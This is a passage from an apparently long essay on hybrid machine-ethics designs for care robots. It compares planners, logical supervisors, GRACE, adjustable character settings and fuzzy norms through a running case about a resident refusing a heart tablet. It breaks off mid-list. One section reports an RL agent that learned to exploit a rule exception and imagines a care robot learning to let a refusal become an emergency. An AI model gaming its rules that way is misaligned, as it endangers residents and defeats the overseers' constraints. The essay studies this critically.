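A statistical model can recognise a refusal in words that nobody anticipated, and people can read and correct an explicit rule. Designers of hybrid systems seek both advantages by using a trained model to perceive the situation, propose an action or draft a rule, and explicit rules to determine, or at least limit, what the robot may do. SLEEC@run.time allows such a division because its rules rely on another program to report that a patient is asleep.

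Another reason to combine learned models with explicit rules is that some robots keep learning after they enter use. Engineers can check a robot before it arrives in a care home, but Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that this is not enough if the system can later acquire new knowledge and objectives. Repeating the whole check after every change may be impossible. Costantini therefore proposes logical checks that run while the system is working and cover the behaviour its designers consider important.

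The designs differ most in which part determines the robot's final decision. Suppose a care-home resident refuses her morning heart tablet, which is dangerous to miss, and asks the robot not to tell the nurse. Depending on the design, a planner, a theorem prover, a trained policy, a setting for the robot's character or a classifier may determine whether the robot tells the nurse.

### A language model drafts and a planner obeys

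Writing rules by hand is slow, so Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, use a language model for the first draft. Their prototype works with a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The user, ideally an expert in the field, goes through four steps:

1. She uploads one file that lists the robot's possible actions and their effects, and another that sets the problem. She also describes the starting situation in plain language and names the principles that matter, such as beneficence and privacy.
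2. A language model writes rules for that situation in ordinary English and explains why it wrote each one. The rules have features marked as ethically good or bad, such as dishonesty. The user adds, deletes and rewords rules, then rates the significance of each feature from 1 to 5.
3. The language model translates the rules into code, and the user checks the code against the English.
4. Another program converts the code into costs for the robot's actions, and the planner produces a plan. The screen shows it beside the plan that the same planner makes without the ethical rules.

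For the heart tablet, the language model might draft one rule that marks telling the nurse as a breach of confidence and another that marks silence about a dangerous refusal as neglect. If the staff give neglect a 5 and breach of confidence a 2, the planner should send the robot to the nurse. The language model drafts the rules beforehand, so it cannot change them at the resident's bedside. But the rules are penalties rather than bans, so the planner can still break one if every other plan has a higher total penalty.

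Zhong and colleagues include elderly care among the prototype's examples. The group's web page, *Machine Ethics*, reports a test of the underlying method on nine planning scenarios in three domains. The generated rules had an average similarity score of 0.82 on Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meanings of texts, and the method produced working code in 82.2% of cases with minimal manual edits. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. Neither figure is an ethicist's rating of the rules or the plans. Similarity is also a weak test of a moral rule, because texts with nearly the same wording, such as "tell the nurse" and "do not tell the nurse", can give opposite instructions.

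The user's review is meant to catch such errors. A nurse could check the English rules, but the third step requires someone who can read planning code, and Zhong and colleagues concede that their intended users probably can't. In a care home, someone other than the person who understands the rule would often have to check its translation.

### A logical supervisor checks each action

A planner needs a description of what every action does. A robot trained by reinforcement learning can work without one, but its policy may output an unacceptable action. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, leave the policy unchanged and put a supervisor in front of it.

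Before each move, the supervisor receives a description of the situation and a list of available actions. It translates both into defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule can give way to an exception or a stronger rule. Some of its rules link abstract duties to concrete actions; for example, sending a message to the nurse counts as disclosing a refusal. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply with the rules. The supervisor removes the others, and the policy picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

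A care home could give the supervisor a rule to keep residents' confidences and a stronger rule to report dangerous refusals. When the resident refuses her heart tablet and asks the robot not to tell anyone, both rules apply and the stronger one prevails. The theorem prover then allows the robot only to tell the nurse, even if the policy has learned that a fourth reminder usually works.

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. The supervisor then assumes each action in turn, scores it by subtracting the number of rules defeated from the number applied, and passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from an ancient Indian school of philosophy, which preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting makes sense when the rules are about equally important. But in a care home, it could stop the robot from reporting a dangerous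 refusal because doing so would break two minor rules about quiet hours and knocking.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player wins by eating all the food in a maze. Eating a ghost earns 200 extra points, but the player can do this only after a "power pellet" has made the ghosts vulnerable. The policy had learned to hunt ghosts, and the supervisor enforced rules against eating them. Each row below covers 1,000 games.

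| Rules enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.04 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.79 |
| Do not eat ghosts, and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| Do not eat ghosts, and avoid whole areas around the pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0 |

With the simple ban, Pac-Man won as often as before and ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, down from about 1,740. In nearly all of these cases, it was caught between two vulnerable ghosts and had no move that obeyed the ban. On an ordinary laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, although ranking the lesser evils took about 46 milliseconds.

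The last two rows show what can go wrong when a supervisor restricts a policy that was trained without the restriction. The widest ban put some of the food out of reach, so Pac-Man could not win. With the narrower ban, Pac-Man could have won, but the policy kept recommending moves that the supervisor blocked. The policy's next choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost ate it. A care robot might similarly wait outside an occupied bedroom for the whole medicine round, because its policy never learned to visit the other residents first.

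In another experiment, Neufeld and colleagues changed the rules to let Pac-Man eat any other ghosts in a game once it had eaten one. Over 1,000 games it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. They concluded that the extra rewards had led the learner into more situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. A learning system can therefore exploit an exception without anyone intending it. If a care robot earned rewards for doses taken and could pressure residents to take them only in emergencies, training might teach it to let a refusal become an emergency.

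The logic does handle duties that arise from a violation, the kind that caused the contradiction in the puzzle about Jones the surgeon. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must be standing still. In a position where every move broke the ban on eating ghosts, the supervisor then recommended only stopping. A care home could use the same kind of rule to make the robot tell the resident whenever it has broken her confidence.

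### Putting the rules into training

Because the supervisor and the policy worked against each other, Neufeld next used the rules during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor penalises violations instead of blocking actions, so the policy can learn a route that avoids breaking the rules.

Agata Ciabattoni and Neufeld explain in AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) that rewarding an agent for obeying a conditional rule can teach it to procrastinate. In ordinary logic, "if a resident refuses, ask her why" is true whenever nobody is refusing. A robot rewarded whenever the rule is true could therefore earn points by staying in an empty corridor. Penalising violations removes that incentive, but early versions of this approach needed trial and error to set the penalties and retraining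 whenever a rule changed.

Their newer method ranks the rules and calculates how large each penalty has to be. Ciabattoni, Neufeld and Radu Florin Tulcan proved that an agent that learns optimal behaviour under these penalties will break the rules as little as possible and give priority to obeying the highest-ranked ones. People can also switch individual rules on and off. In a test on a simulated grid, the agent had to follow a rule to avoid dangerous areas and a higher-ranked rule to reach a market by a deadline. It crossed a dangerous area once because it could not reach the market any other way. Later, it did not cross again when doing so would only have brought in more resources.

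In the heart tablet case, a home would rank reporting dangerous refusals above keeping confidences, and a well-trained robot would tell the nurse. Here the trained policy's choice is final because nothing checks it at the bedside. The proof covers only optimal behaviour, which a robot trained for a limited time in a busy care home may not reach. A home that wanted a firmer limit could also keep the supervisor.

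### GRACE and the separation of reasons from means

Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) as an alternative to using a single policy to determine both what is useful and what is right. A moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, such as "report the risk" or "protect this information". A decision-making module, which can be almost any trained model, selects how to pursue its goal within those limits. A guard then checks the specific action before the system carries it out. A person or committee acting as moral advisor can object afterwards and give a reason.

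The moral module uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is a fact that supports an action by default. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out the mathematics for an earlier version. A reason theory consists of default rules *D* and a ranking <, to which the robot adds the facts *W* of its situation. For the heart tablet, *D* could contain two rules:

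- δ₁: the resident has asked for silence → keep quiet
- δ₂: missing the dose is dangerous → tell the nurse

*W* contains both facts and the statement that the robot cannot both keep quiet and tell the nurse. The program considers every set of rules the robot might act on, and Horty calls each set a scenario. Given a scenario, a rule is binding if its condition holds, the facts and the scenario's conclusions don't contradict what it recommends, and no higher-ranked rule that applies conflicts with it. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that scenario.

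| Scenario | Proper if the rules are unranked? | Proper if δ₁ < δ₂? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | No | No |
| δ₁ only (keep quiet) | Yes | No |
| δ₂ only (tell the nurse) | Yes | Yes |
| Both rules | No | No |

If δ₂ ranks higher than δ₁, it defeats δ₁ and the robot must tell the nurse. If neither ranks higher, there are two proper scenarios and the logic supports either action. The agent designed by Baum and colleagues then picks one at random. GRACE passes both actions to the trained model, which may choose between them based on how likely the harm is or how well each action serves its goal.

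Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy chatbot. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow patients' explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Because the message reveals where he will be, the privacy rule applies. No other rule does, so the chatbot does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm. The moral module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harms and ranks it above the privacy rule.

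The patient then repeats the message but asks the chatbot not to intervene. Nobody has ranked preventing harm against following a patient's wishes, so both actions are permissible and the trained model chooses between them. If the model chooses to call for help, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

This case is almost the same as the resident's request, and it shows a weakness in the division of labour. The rules settle the easier conflicts but leave the hardest one to the statistical model. A defender can say that the gap is at least visible and that the advisor can close it with one more ruling. That is an advantage over a single policy, but the ruling has to be precise. If the advisor ranks "foreseeable harm" above wishes because of a heart drug, the robot may also report a resident who skips a mild painkiller. A fixed ranking cannot take account of the drug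 unless the rules mention it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), by Lisa Dargasz, describes another form of Horty's logic in which reasons determine the ranking, so it can vary with the context.

The evidence for GRACE is still mostly conceptual. Proof-of-concept programs exist for a reinforcement-learning agent and for language models, and Jahn and colleagues are building a full version. They plan to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably the system follows them and whether it can learn from real human overseers.

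### A robot that can bend a rule

In the designs so far, a robot breaks a rule only when another rule overrides it or when following it would incur a larger penalty. Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur built a simulated eldercare robot that can also depart from a rule when doing so would help someone. They call this pro-social rule bending. They argue that a robot in a home has to consider the interests of patients, care workers and relatives, and that acceptable behaviour varies between places and changes over time. No single set of rules would suit every home, and building a new robot for each would be difficult. They therefore give the robot an adjustable character, an idea they take from virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express.

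The robot's ethical governor takes the situation, the rules and the interests at stake as inputs and outputs the action the robot should take. It evaluates whether bending a rule would do enough good to justify it, and the character settings affect how much good is required.

To use invented numbers for the resident's request, suppose telling the nurse would break a rule of confidentiality, reduce the resident's autonomy by 4 points and protect 6 points of well-being. A robot whose character weighs the two equally would break the rule and tell the nurse, since 6 is more than 4. If the home doubled the weight on autonomy, the loss would rise to 8 and the robot would keep quiet, so the character setting determines whether the robot follows the rule.

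Ramanayake and Nallur's test case is a conflict between autonomy and well-being that they call the Bathroom Dilemma. The robot's main task is to follow an older person who lives alone and record her daily activities, but following her into the bathroom would intrude on her privacy, and staying outside could leave her without help. They compared the robot's choice under their governor with its choices under deontological reasoning, which follows duties, and utilitarian reasoning, which maximises overall good. Under a strict duty to stay out, a robot would wait outside no matter how long she stayed in. A utilitarian robot might go in too readily, because a small chance of a fatal fall can outweigh the certainty of embarrassing her.

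In further simulations, they changed the robot's character to show that its behaviour towards the resident changed too, and then consulted ethicists about its responses to find possible shortcomings. Consulting ethicists is a better check than comparing the program with its own rules, and none of the other hybrid designs described here has been checked this way. It still leaves open who should set the character. A daughter worried about falls would probably choose differently from her mother, who values her privacy and has to live with the robot.

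Even when a robot's character can be adjusted, someone still has to write the rest of the system. Zhong and colleagues cite Ramanayake and Nallur's robot as an example of hybrid design, and say that such designs typically still need extensive manual effort to encode rules or examples.

### When the ethical rule is a threshold

The term "neuro-symbolic" can also cover systems with very little in the way of explicit rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a governor for robot arms. It gives a written description of a task to DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on everyday actions labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The model's output is a probability for each label, *p*, from which the governor calculates a risk:

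*R* = 0.6 × *p*(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − max *p*) + 0.2 × Var(*p*)

The second term measures the model's uncertainty, and the third measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If *R* is below a chosen threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

With only two labels, all three terms depend on the same number, and *R* rises whenever *p*(unsafe) rises. A threshold on *R* is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the classifier's output, so the classifier effectively determines the decision. For the task "tell the nurse about the refusal although the resident asked for silence", the robot would get a number but no reason. Moving to a safe position would mean telling nobody, which is the dangerous outcome here.

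The classifier was correct about 73% of the time. It missed about a third of the unacceptable actions (419 of 1,285). Its errors on new examples grew more serious as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the training data. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a layer above ordinary physical safety controls and tested it on simulated task descriptions. A short formula around a weak classifier does not provide the readable moral limits that make the other hybrids attractive.

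### If the model misreports the situation

The main objection to hybrid designs is that the rules depend on the model describing the situation accurately. If the speech recogniser transcribes "don't tell the nurse" as "do tell the nurse", the theorem prover will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise. The chance of an error also grows with the number of facts the robot has to establish. Suppose there are four: which tablet this is, whether the resident refused it, whether she understood the risk and whether she asked for silence. If the robot is right about each 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get at least one wrong in nearly one case out of five.

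The published tests mostly avoid this problem. In Pac-Man, the supervisor received the exact position of every ghost. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex settings the supervisor's reasoning will depend on how accurately the agent perceives its surroundings. Baum and colleagues' robot has to choose between rescuing a drowning person and waiting for someone to cross a bridge, and it receives the morally relevant facts as ready-made labels. They also assume that the robot has already learned which movements count as a rescue, and call learning this a challenge for future work.

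The objection holds even when the microphones work, because some of the reported facts contain moral judgements. The nurse and the resident would argue partly about whether harm is "foreseeable" or a refusal is an "explicit wish". If a trained model applies those labels, it makes part of the decision before the rules are applied. Robot constitutions have the same difficulty with the word "consent".

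One reply is to make the rules cautious about uncertain facts. Neufeld and colleagues count a move as eating a ghost if it could reasonably lead to that, since the ghost's next move is uncertain. This works when one error is clearly worse than the other. It is less help with the resident's request, because telling the nurse could breach her privacy and staying silent could harm her health.

Designers can also make mistakes easier to trace. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor records its representation of the situation whenever no compliant action is available. In an early test of the ban on eating the blue ghost, Pac-Man ate it without breaking any rule as written, because the ghost became vulnerable just after Pac-Man had committed to its move. Neufeld and colleagues found this by examining the records, and added a rule to keep Pac-Man out of such positions. In GRACE, the moral module can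 use the advisor's objection to determine whether it permitted the wrong kind of action or the other modules failed to stay within its limits. Tracing a mistake in this way can help protect later residents, but it does less for a resident whose confidence the robot has already broken.

Further checks can catch some errors sooner. The guard in GRACE may use its own observations, and Costantini would let a system test whether expected events follow and take countermeasures if they don't. For example, if the robot has recorded a refusal but the pill box is empty ten minutes later, it should check whether the record is wrong. The extra check helps only if it uses independent evidence, because a guard that relies on the same faulty transcript as the moral module will miss the same error.

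The best argument for dividing the work between learned models and explicit rules is that it turns part of a moral problem into a factual one. Engineers can compare a robot's reports that residents are asleep with what nurses find, and improve the sensor without changing the rules. That is much easier than finding out why a single trained policy behaved badly. This approach works less well for judging whether a resident understands the risk of missing her heart tablet. A robot that is unsure what she said can ask her again, but if it is unsure whether she understood, the obvious person to ask is the nurse, and that would mean revealing what the resident said in confidence.

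## What each approach can and cannot express

A robot can act on a moral distinction only if its rules or parameters can represent it. When a resident refuses a tablet, a care home might want the robot to accept the refusal unless the dose is vital, and to accept it even then if the nurse already knows. The home might also forbid the robot to give anyone's data to anyone without consent, and require it to call for help within four minutes of a fall. It might want the robot to treat a highly distressed resident differently from a mildly annoyed one, and will probably want it to intrude more when more is at stake. The approaches differ in which of these demands they can meet.

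### Exceptions, duties about everyone and deadlines

SLEEC rules handle exceptions to exceptions by nesting each one inside the last, as in the curtain rule. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gets a similar effect without writing any exceptions. Its program assigns priorities to ethical properties, including 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for autonomy and 40 for privacy. It records only whether an action violates each property. It compares two actions at the highest priority where their numbers of violations differ, and ranks the one with fewer violations higher.

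Suppose the resident refuses her heart tablet and asks the robot not to tell the nurse. Telling the nurse violates autonomy and privacy, but silence violates the duty to avoid serious harm, which ranks higher, so the robot tells the nurse. If the tablet is a vitamin, silence violates no duty and the robot keeps quiet. Nobody had to write an emergency exception to privacy, and the program can still report that it breached her privacy. But the ranking also limits which exceptions are possible. In MedEthEx, a religious patient's refusal should stand even though he will probably die, but this ranking would override it. To respect his refusal, a home would have to add a property for fully autonomous refusals and rank it above protecting life.

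Propositional logic, which the curtain rule uses, has more trouble with a duty that covers everyone, because each letter stands for one complete statement. A rule set for a home with 30 residents and 40 possible recipients of their data would need 1,200 copies of the ban on sharing without consent, and 40 more for each new resident. Answer set programming and Prolog have variables, so one rule can cover every pair: do not share *X*'s data with *Y* unless *X* has consented to it. Troquard and colleagues use variables this way for a queue at a public office, where someone can choose to give up her turn to a person with a disability who arrived later.

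Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that ethical principles do not need predicate logic, which uses variables, because they depend only on how far each action satisfies each duty. This is defensible, but it leaves some of the reasoning to another part of the robot, which has to check whose consent is missing before it can score a disclosure. People who read the principle will not see that check.

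Statistical models have a different problem with such duties, which is that they can't guarantee they will fulfil them for everyone. As Drechsler and Plump point out, training can strongly discourage an action and still leave some probability that it will happen. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, also object that classical statistical methods leave out the relations between the parts of what they describe. Their objection applies to a classifier that reads a table of symptoms, but a language model can respond differently when Carla's daughter asks for Carla's chart than when she asks for Dave's.

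In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) test the rules themselves by considering what would happen if everyone followed them. A programmer may give a robot a plan only if she can rationally believe that her reasons for it would still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. Suppose a robot hides tablets in pudding because residents don't suspect pudding. If every care robot did this, residents would suspect pudding, so the plan fails the test. Duty scores for a single act of hiding a tablet could not show this failure, because it depends on what other robots do.

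A rule with a deadline has to represent time, which the simple logical form of the curtain rule can't do. Some software for checking SLEEC rules can, and this allowed Calinescu and colleagues to find the clash between the fall rule and the smoke alarm rule. Anderson and Anderson deliberately keep time and probability out of their principles. Both affect the duty scores instead. This suits a missed dose that grows more dangerous by the hour, but anyone who wants to know the deadline has to look in the scoring program. A model like Delphi can take a delay into account if the description mentions it.

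### When the outcome depends on the stakes

The obvious way to balance duties is to give each a fixed weight, multiply and add. Anderson and colleagues rejected this in 2006 because fixed weights could not capture the relationships between duties in the experts' verdicts, a result that Anderson and Anderson say they had proved formally. (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi nevertheless describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum.)

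An illustration with invented scores shows the difficulty. Suppose a robot scores each action for benefit and autonomy, in that order. When little is at stake, experts would give up one point of benefit to gain one point of autonomy, so they prefer an action with differentials of (−1, +1). When more is at stake, they would give up two points of autonomy to gain two of benefit, so they also prefer one with (+2, −2). With weights *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy, the two verdicts require:

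- −*b* + *a* > 0, so *a* must be greater than *b*
- 2*b* − 2*a* > 0, so *b* must be greater than *a*

No weights satisfy both. Doubling every differential only doubles the total, so a weighted sum cannot give one verdict for small stakes and the opposite one for large stakes in the same proportion. Two threshold clauses can. One action is preferable to another if either of these holds:

- Large benefit: its benefit differential is at least 2.
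- Modest cost: its benefit differential is at least −1 and its autonomy differential is at least 1.

The real verdicts behind MedEthEx produce the same contradiction. The weights are *n* for non-maleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. Accepting the religious patient's refusal had differentials of (−4, −4, +3), so 3*a* must be greater than 4(*n* + *b*). Trying again to persuade the chemotherapy patient had differentials of (+2, +2, −2), so *a* must be less than *n* + *b*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

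In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit use machine learning to estimate the strength of different moral reasons. Learning can save people from guessing at the weights, but if a system simply adds them up, it still can't express moral judgments that no set of weights would produce.

Fixed weights can reproduce MedEthEx's answers in all 18 possible cases if the scale is changed. For example, accepting a fully autonomous refusal could score +8 for autonomy instead of +2, with weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.9 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy. So the 2006 result rules out fixed weights on the scales that Anderson and colleagues chose, but not on every scale.

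Hooker and Kim's objection to scored duties suggests that this repair fails when many people gain from violating a duty. They imagine a company that could boost its share price by testifying falsely and sending an innocent manager to prison. If one shareholder gains a point, a score of −2 for violating the manager's autonomy is enough to prevent this, but if ten thousand gain a point each, the score has to be −10,001. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) observes that some principles might need infinite weights.

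An infinite weight works like the strict priorities in *Formal Raising*, under which no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Thresholds are less strict, since a clause can require that autonomy not fall below some level, however large the benefit, and still let the duties trade off above that level. Hooker and Kim's objection is therefore stronger against weighted sums than against the rules that the Andersons' programs learn.

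### When no action is best

Threshold clauses have a price, which appears when the robot has more than two options. Suppose it can accept a refusal, scored (0, 2) for benefit and autonomy, remind the resident again (1, 1) or tell the nurse (2, 0). The two clauses in the illustration rank them as follows:

| Comparison | Differentials | Clause that applies | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or remind | (−1, +1) for accepting | Modest cost | Accept |
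| Remind or tell the nurse | (−1, +1) for reminding | Modest cost | Remind |
| Tell the nurse or accept | (+2, −2) for telling | Large benefit | Tell the nurse |

Each action ranks below another, so there is no best action. Any rule that uses only differentials and matches both expert verdicts will produce the same cycle, so the cycle is not due to these particular clauses. A weighted sum cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each action a single total. Strict priorities cannot produce one either.

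Anderson and Anderson state that a GenEth principle can define a transitive ordering, in which an action that beats a second action also beats everything the second one beats. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues had treated the transitivity of the relationships between duties as an open question. The form of the rule does not ensure transitivity, and even the four conditions that MedEthEx learned allow a cycle. With scores listed in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, an action scored (−2, 0, +2) beats one scored (+2, 0, −1), which beats one scored (0, 0, +1), which beats the original action.

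This cycle never arises in MedEthEx, which only compares accepting a refusal with trying again. But the Andersons' eldercare robot has six actions and, as Liao and colleagues describe, uses its principle to sort them all. If the principle contained a cycle, the result could depend on the order of the comparisons. In the illustration, a program that first compares accepting with reminding, then compares the winner with telling the nurse, will tell the nurse. If it first compares reminding with telling the nurse, then compares the winner with accepting, it will accept the refusal.

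Engineers can look for cycles before the robot goes into use. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give at most 1,024 situations, so a program could check all six actions in each one. When it finds a cycle, the ethicist has to withdraw a verdict or describe the cases in more detail.

### The cost of working out what the rules require

Richer rules can also take longer to evaluate. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules entails a particular duty is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if there is always a quick way to confirm a "no" answer, in this case by checking one assignment of true and false values that satisfies all the rules but not the duty. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Unless P = NP, which few experts expect, every method will be slow for some large sets of rules.

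This remains true even if each condition and duty is a single statement or its negation, so keeping conditions short doesn't give designers that guarantee. The problem becomes easy if every condition is negative, such as "the user is not dressed", and every duty is positive, such as "open the curtains". Few useful sets of rules would naturally take that form. The curtain rule doesn't fit, because it begins with a positive condition, that the user has made a request.

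The theoretical difficulty hardly matters for a set of nine rules, like the one De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for a rehabilitation centre. If nine rules involved 20 yes-or-no statements, there would be 1,048,576 ways to assign true and false, and an ordinary computer could try them all in about a second. A working robot also observes most of the conditions, which leaves far fewer assignments. But the number of assignments doubles with each extra unknown, so the difficulty is more likely to arise when engineers check hundreds of rules for conflicts in every possible situation. General-purpose programs called SAT solvers can often do this check much faster than the worst case suggests.

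### Degrees of distress

In the curtain rule, the user either is or isn't "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that such two-valued logic is too crude for ethics. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1.

Their method estimates distress from a person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It first calculates how far each reading belongs to categories such as "medium" and "high". Each fuzzy rule then links a combination of categories to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A rule's weight, *w*, is the lowest degree to which any of its conditions holds. The overall distress is the weighted average of the rules' values, *D*:

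distress = sum of (*D* × *w*) ÷ sum of *w*

Assadi and Inverardi report a score of 0.635 for one case but leave out the arithmetic. Invented readings can produce the same score. Suppose an undressed resident's heart rate is medium to degree 0.55 and high to degree 0.45, and that each of her other readings belongs entirely to one category. Two rules then apply:

1. With a medium heart rate, the rule gives medium distress, with a weight of 0.55.
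2. With a high heart rate, the rule gives high distress, with a weight of 0.45.

Her distress is (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635. The cut-off for "highly distressed" is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

The method also assigns a degree to each item of clothing. In one example, the user sets her threshold for being dressed at 0.8 and assigns 0.4 to a top and 0.5 to trousers. Wearing both gives a total of 0.9, so she counts as dressed. In another example, a sock and a hat, at 0.12 and 0.11, total only 0.23, far below the threshold. Residents with different standards of modesty can therefore have different thresholds, which the original rule could not express.

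The numbers still depend on a good deal of judgement. Assadi and Inverardi choose 0.6 because they think higher scores indicate mainly high distress. But if only medium and high rules apply, the formula gives a score above 0.6 once the high rules have more than a third of the weight. In the worked example, medium distress has the greater weight, yet the resident counts as highly distressed. Somebody also has to decide how much distress each of the 81 combinations of four readings with three categories indicates. A resident weeping quietly might have normal readings, and one who has just climbed the stairs might have abnormal readings without being distressed.

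The method finally turns the degree back into a yes or no, so a resident at 0.59 gets closed curtains and one at 0.61 gets open ones, although they are almost equally upset. It might be better to use the degree to choose a middle course, such as offering a dressing gown.

### Words that leave room for argument

Fuzzy logic helps with words like "distressed" if people can agree on what to measure. Other terms are open-textured, meaning new cases can always raise doubts about whether they apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but might not cover toy cars or roller skates. "Consent" is also open-textured. A care home resident who nods while half asleep may or may not have consented, and measuring the nod more precisely would not settle the question.

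Drechsler and Plump's program chooses a recommendation that sets out the facts over one that uses misleading emotional pressure, because the pressure violates autonomy and a duty not to manipulate. But the program takes "manipulates the person" as an input already marked true or false. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that its choice may therefore be formally correct but wrong for the actual conversation. GenEth's rules have the same limit, because somebody has to score the actions before the rules can be applied.

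### Objections to any fixed list of features

Moral particularists go further and doubt that any list of features could be adequate. Jonathan Dancy argues that a reason for an action in one case can be no reason at all, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. A nurse's visit usually comforts a lonely resident, which is a reason to call the nurse. But if the resident has started refusing tablets to get visits, the same comfort may be a reason not to call.

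GenEth's rules contain only lower bounds, so if an action wins a comparison, raising its score on any duty can never make it lose. The rules therefore rest on the assumption that each duty always counts in the same direction, which Dancy denies.

Anderson and Anderson have a partial reply, because GenEth's list of duties can grow when verdicts conflict. The case of the lonely resident might lead the ethicist to add a duty not to encourage refusals. Comfort would still count in favour of calling the nurse, but the new duty could outweigh it. SLEEC rules can handle the case more simply, with an exception that reverses the default.

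A particularist can answer that someone has to notice each such case first, and that there is no end to them. That seems right about moral life in general, but it is a weaker objection for a robot with six possible actions. Its designers need only a list that works for those actions and a way to hand over the cases it doesn't fit. A system that learns from cases also isn't necessarily particularist. GenEth learns from cases and produces a general principle, although Dyoub and colleagues align bottom-up design with particularism.

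The ethics of care raises a different objection, that a table of duty scores leaves out most of what matters. Two residents with the same scores get the same answer, even if one has trusted the night nurse for years and the other is frightened of him. Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) contrasted moral thinking about rights and rules with thinking about relationships and responsibilities. The political theorist Joan Tronto later described good care as requiring attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to how the person receives it.

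Designers can record some of these facts. A rule could specify which nurse the robot should call for which resident, and SLEEC consultations include questions about empathy and culture. Experts can also use the ethics of care to judge described cases, as those in Chen and colleagues' survey did with pill sorting. But part of the objection is about how someone acts, such as whether they give a reminder patiently and listen to the answer. A rule for choosing between "remind" and "notify" doesn't capture this, however many features it has. A home could reasonably conclude that the robot should notify someone sooner than it would based on its duty scores, because a person can offer attention that the robot can't.

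### What statistical models gain, and what training leaves out

Statistical models are strongest on the demands that a fixed list handles badly. A language model can take in a whole description, including that the resident trusts one nurse and fears another, even if no one has created a field for that information. It can respond to degrees of distress in how she speaks. It can also let the same fact count for an action in one situation and against it in another, as Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear showed. Its training text contains more borderline uses of words like "consent" than any short definition offers.

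Statistical models such as neural networks can in principle represent almost anything. The mathematician George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If a moral judgement is such a function, some set of parameters comes close to it. The theorem does not show that training will find those parameters.

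Suppose a home trains a model on 1,000 judged refusals of important medicines, and the judges thought the robot should tell the nurse about all except the four based on religious conviction. A model that always recommends telling the nurse matches 99.6% of the judgements. Learning the exception would improve the match only slightly, and the model may learn the wrong exception. If those four residents were also the only ones who refused politely, the examples fit "respect polite refusals" just as well as "respect religious refusals". Delphi had a similar problem in practice, as it could represent differences between countries' customs but had learned only some of them.

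Inductive logic programming can pick the wrong feature too, but people can read the word "polite" in the resulting rule and object to it. With a statistical model, they have to test for the mistake. The home could give the model pairs of descriptions that differ only in the reason for the refusal and see whether the verdict changes. This works well, but only for distinctions somebody has already thought of, such as religion.

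## How each approach fails in situations nobody foresaw

A care home can test a robot only on situations that somebody has imagined, and its residents will face others. In those situations, hand-written rules can fail to cover a patient because of the order of their exceptions, and learned rules can lack a term for the relevant fact. Statistical models usually have the term, but may answer the same question differently when somebody rewords it.

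### A patient in pain who finishes the set

The exercise rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for their rehabilitation robot looks careful. It has a default and three exceptions:

1. If the patient is not exercising, show her the next exercise after a minute's rest,
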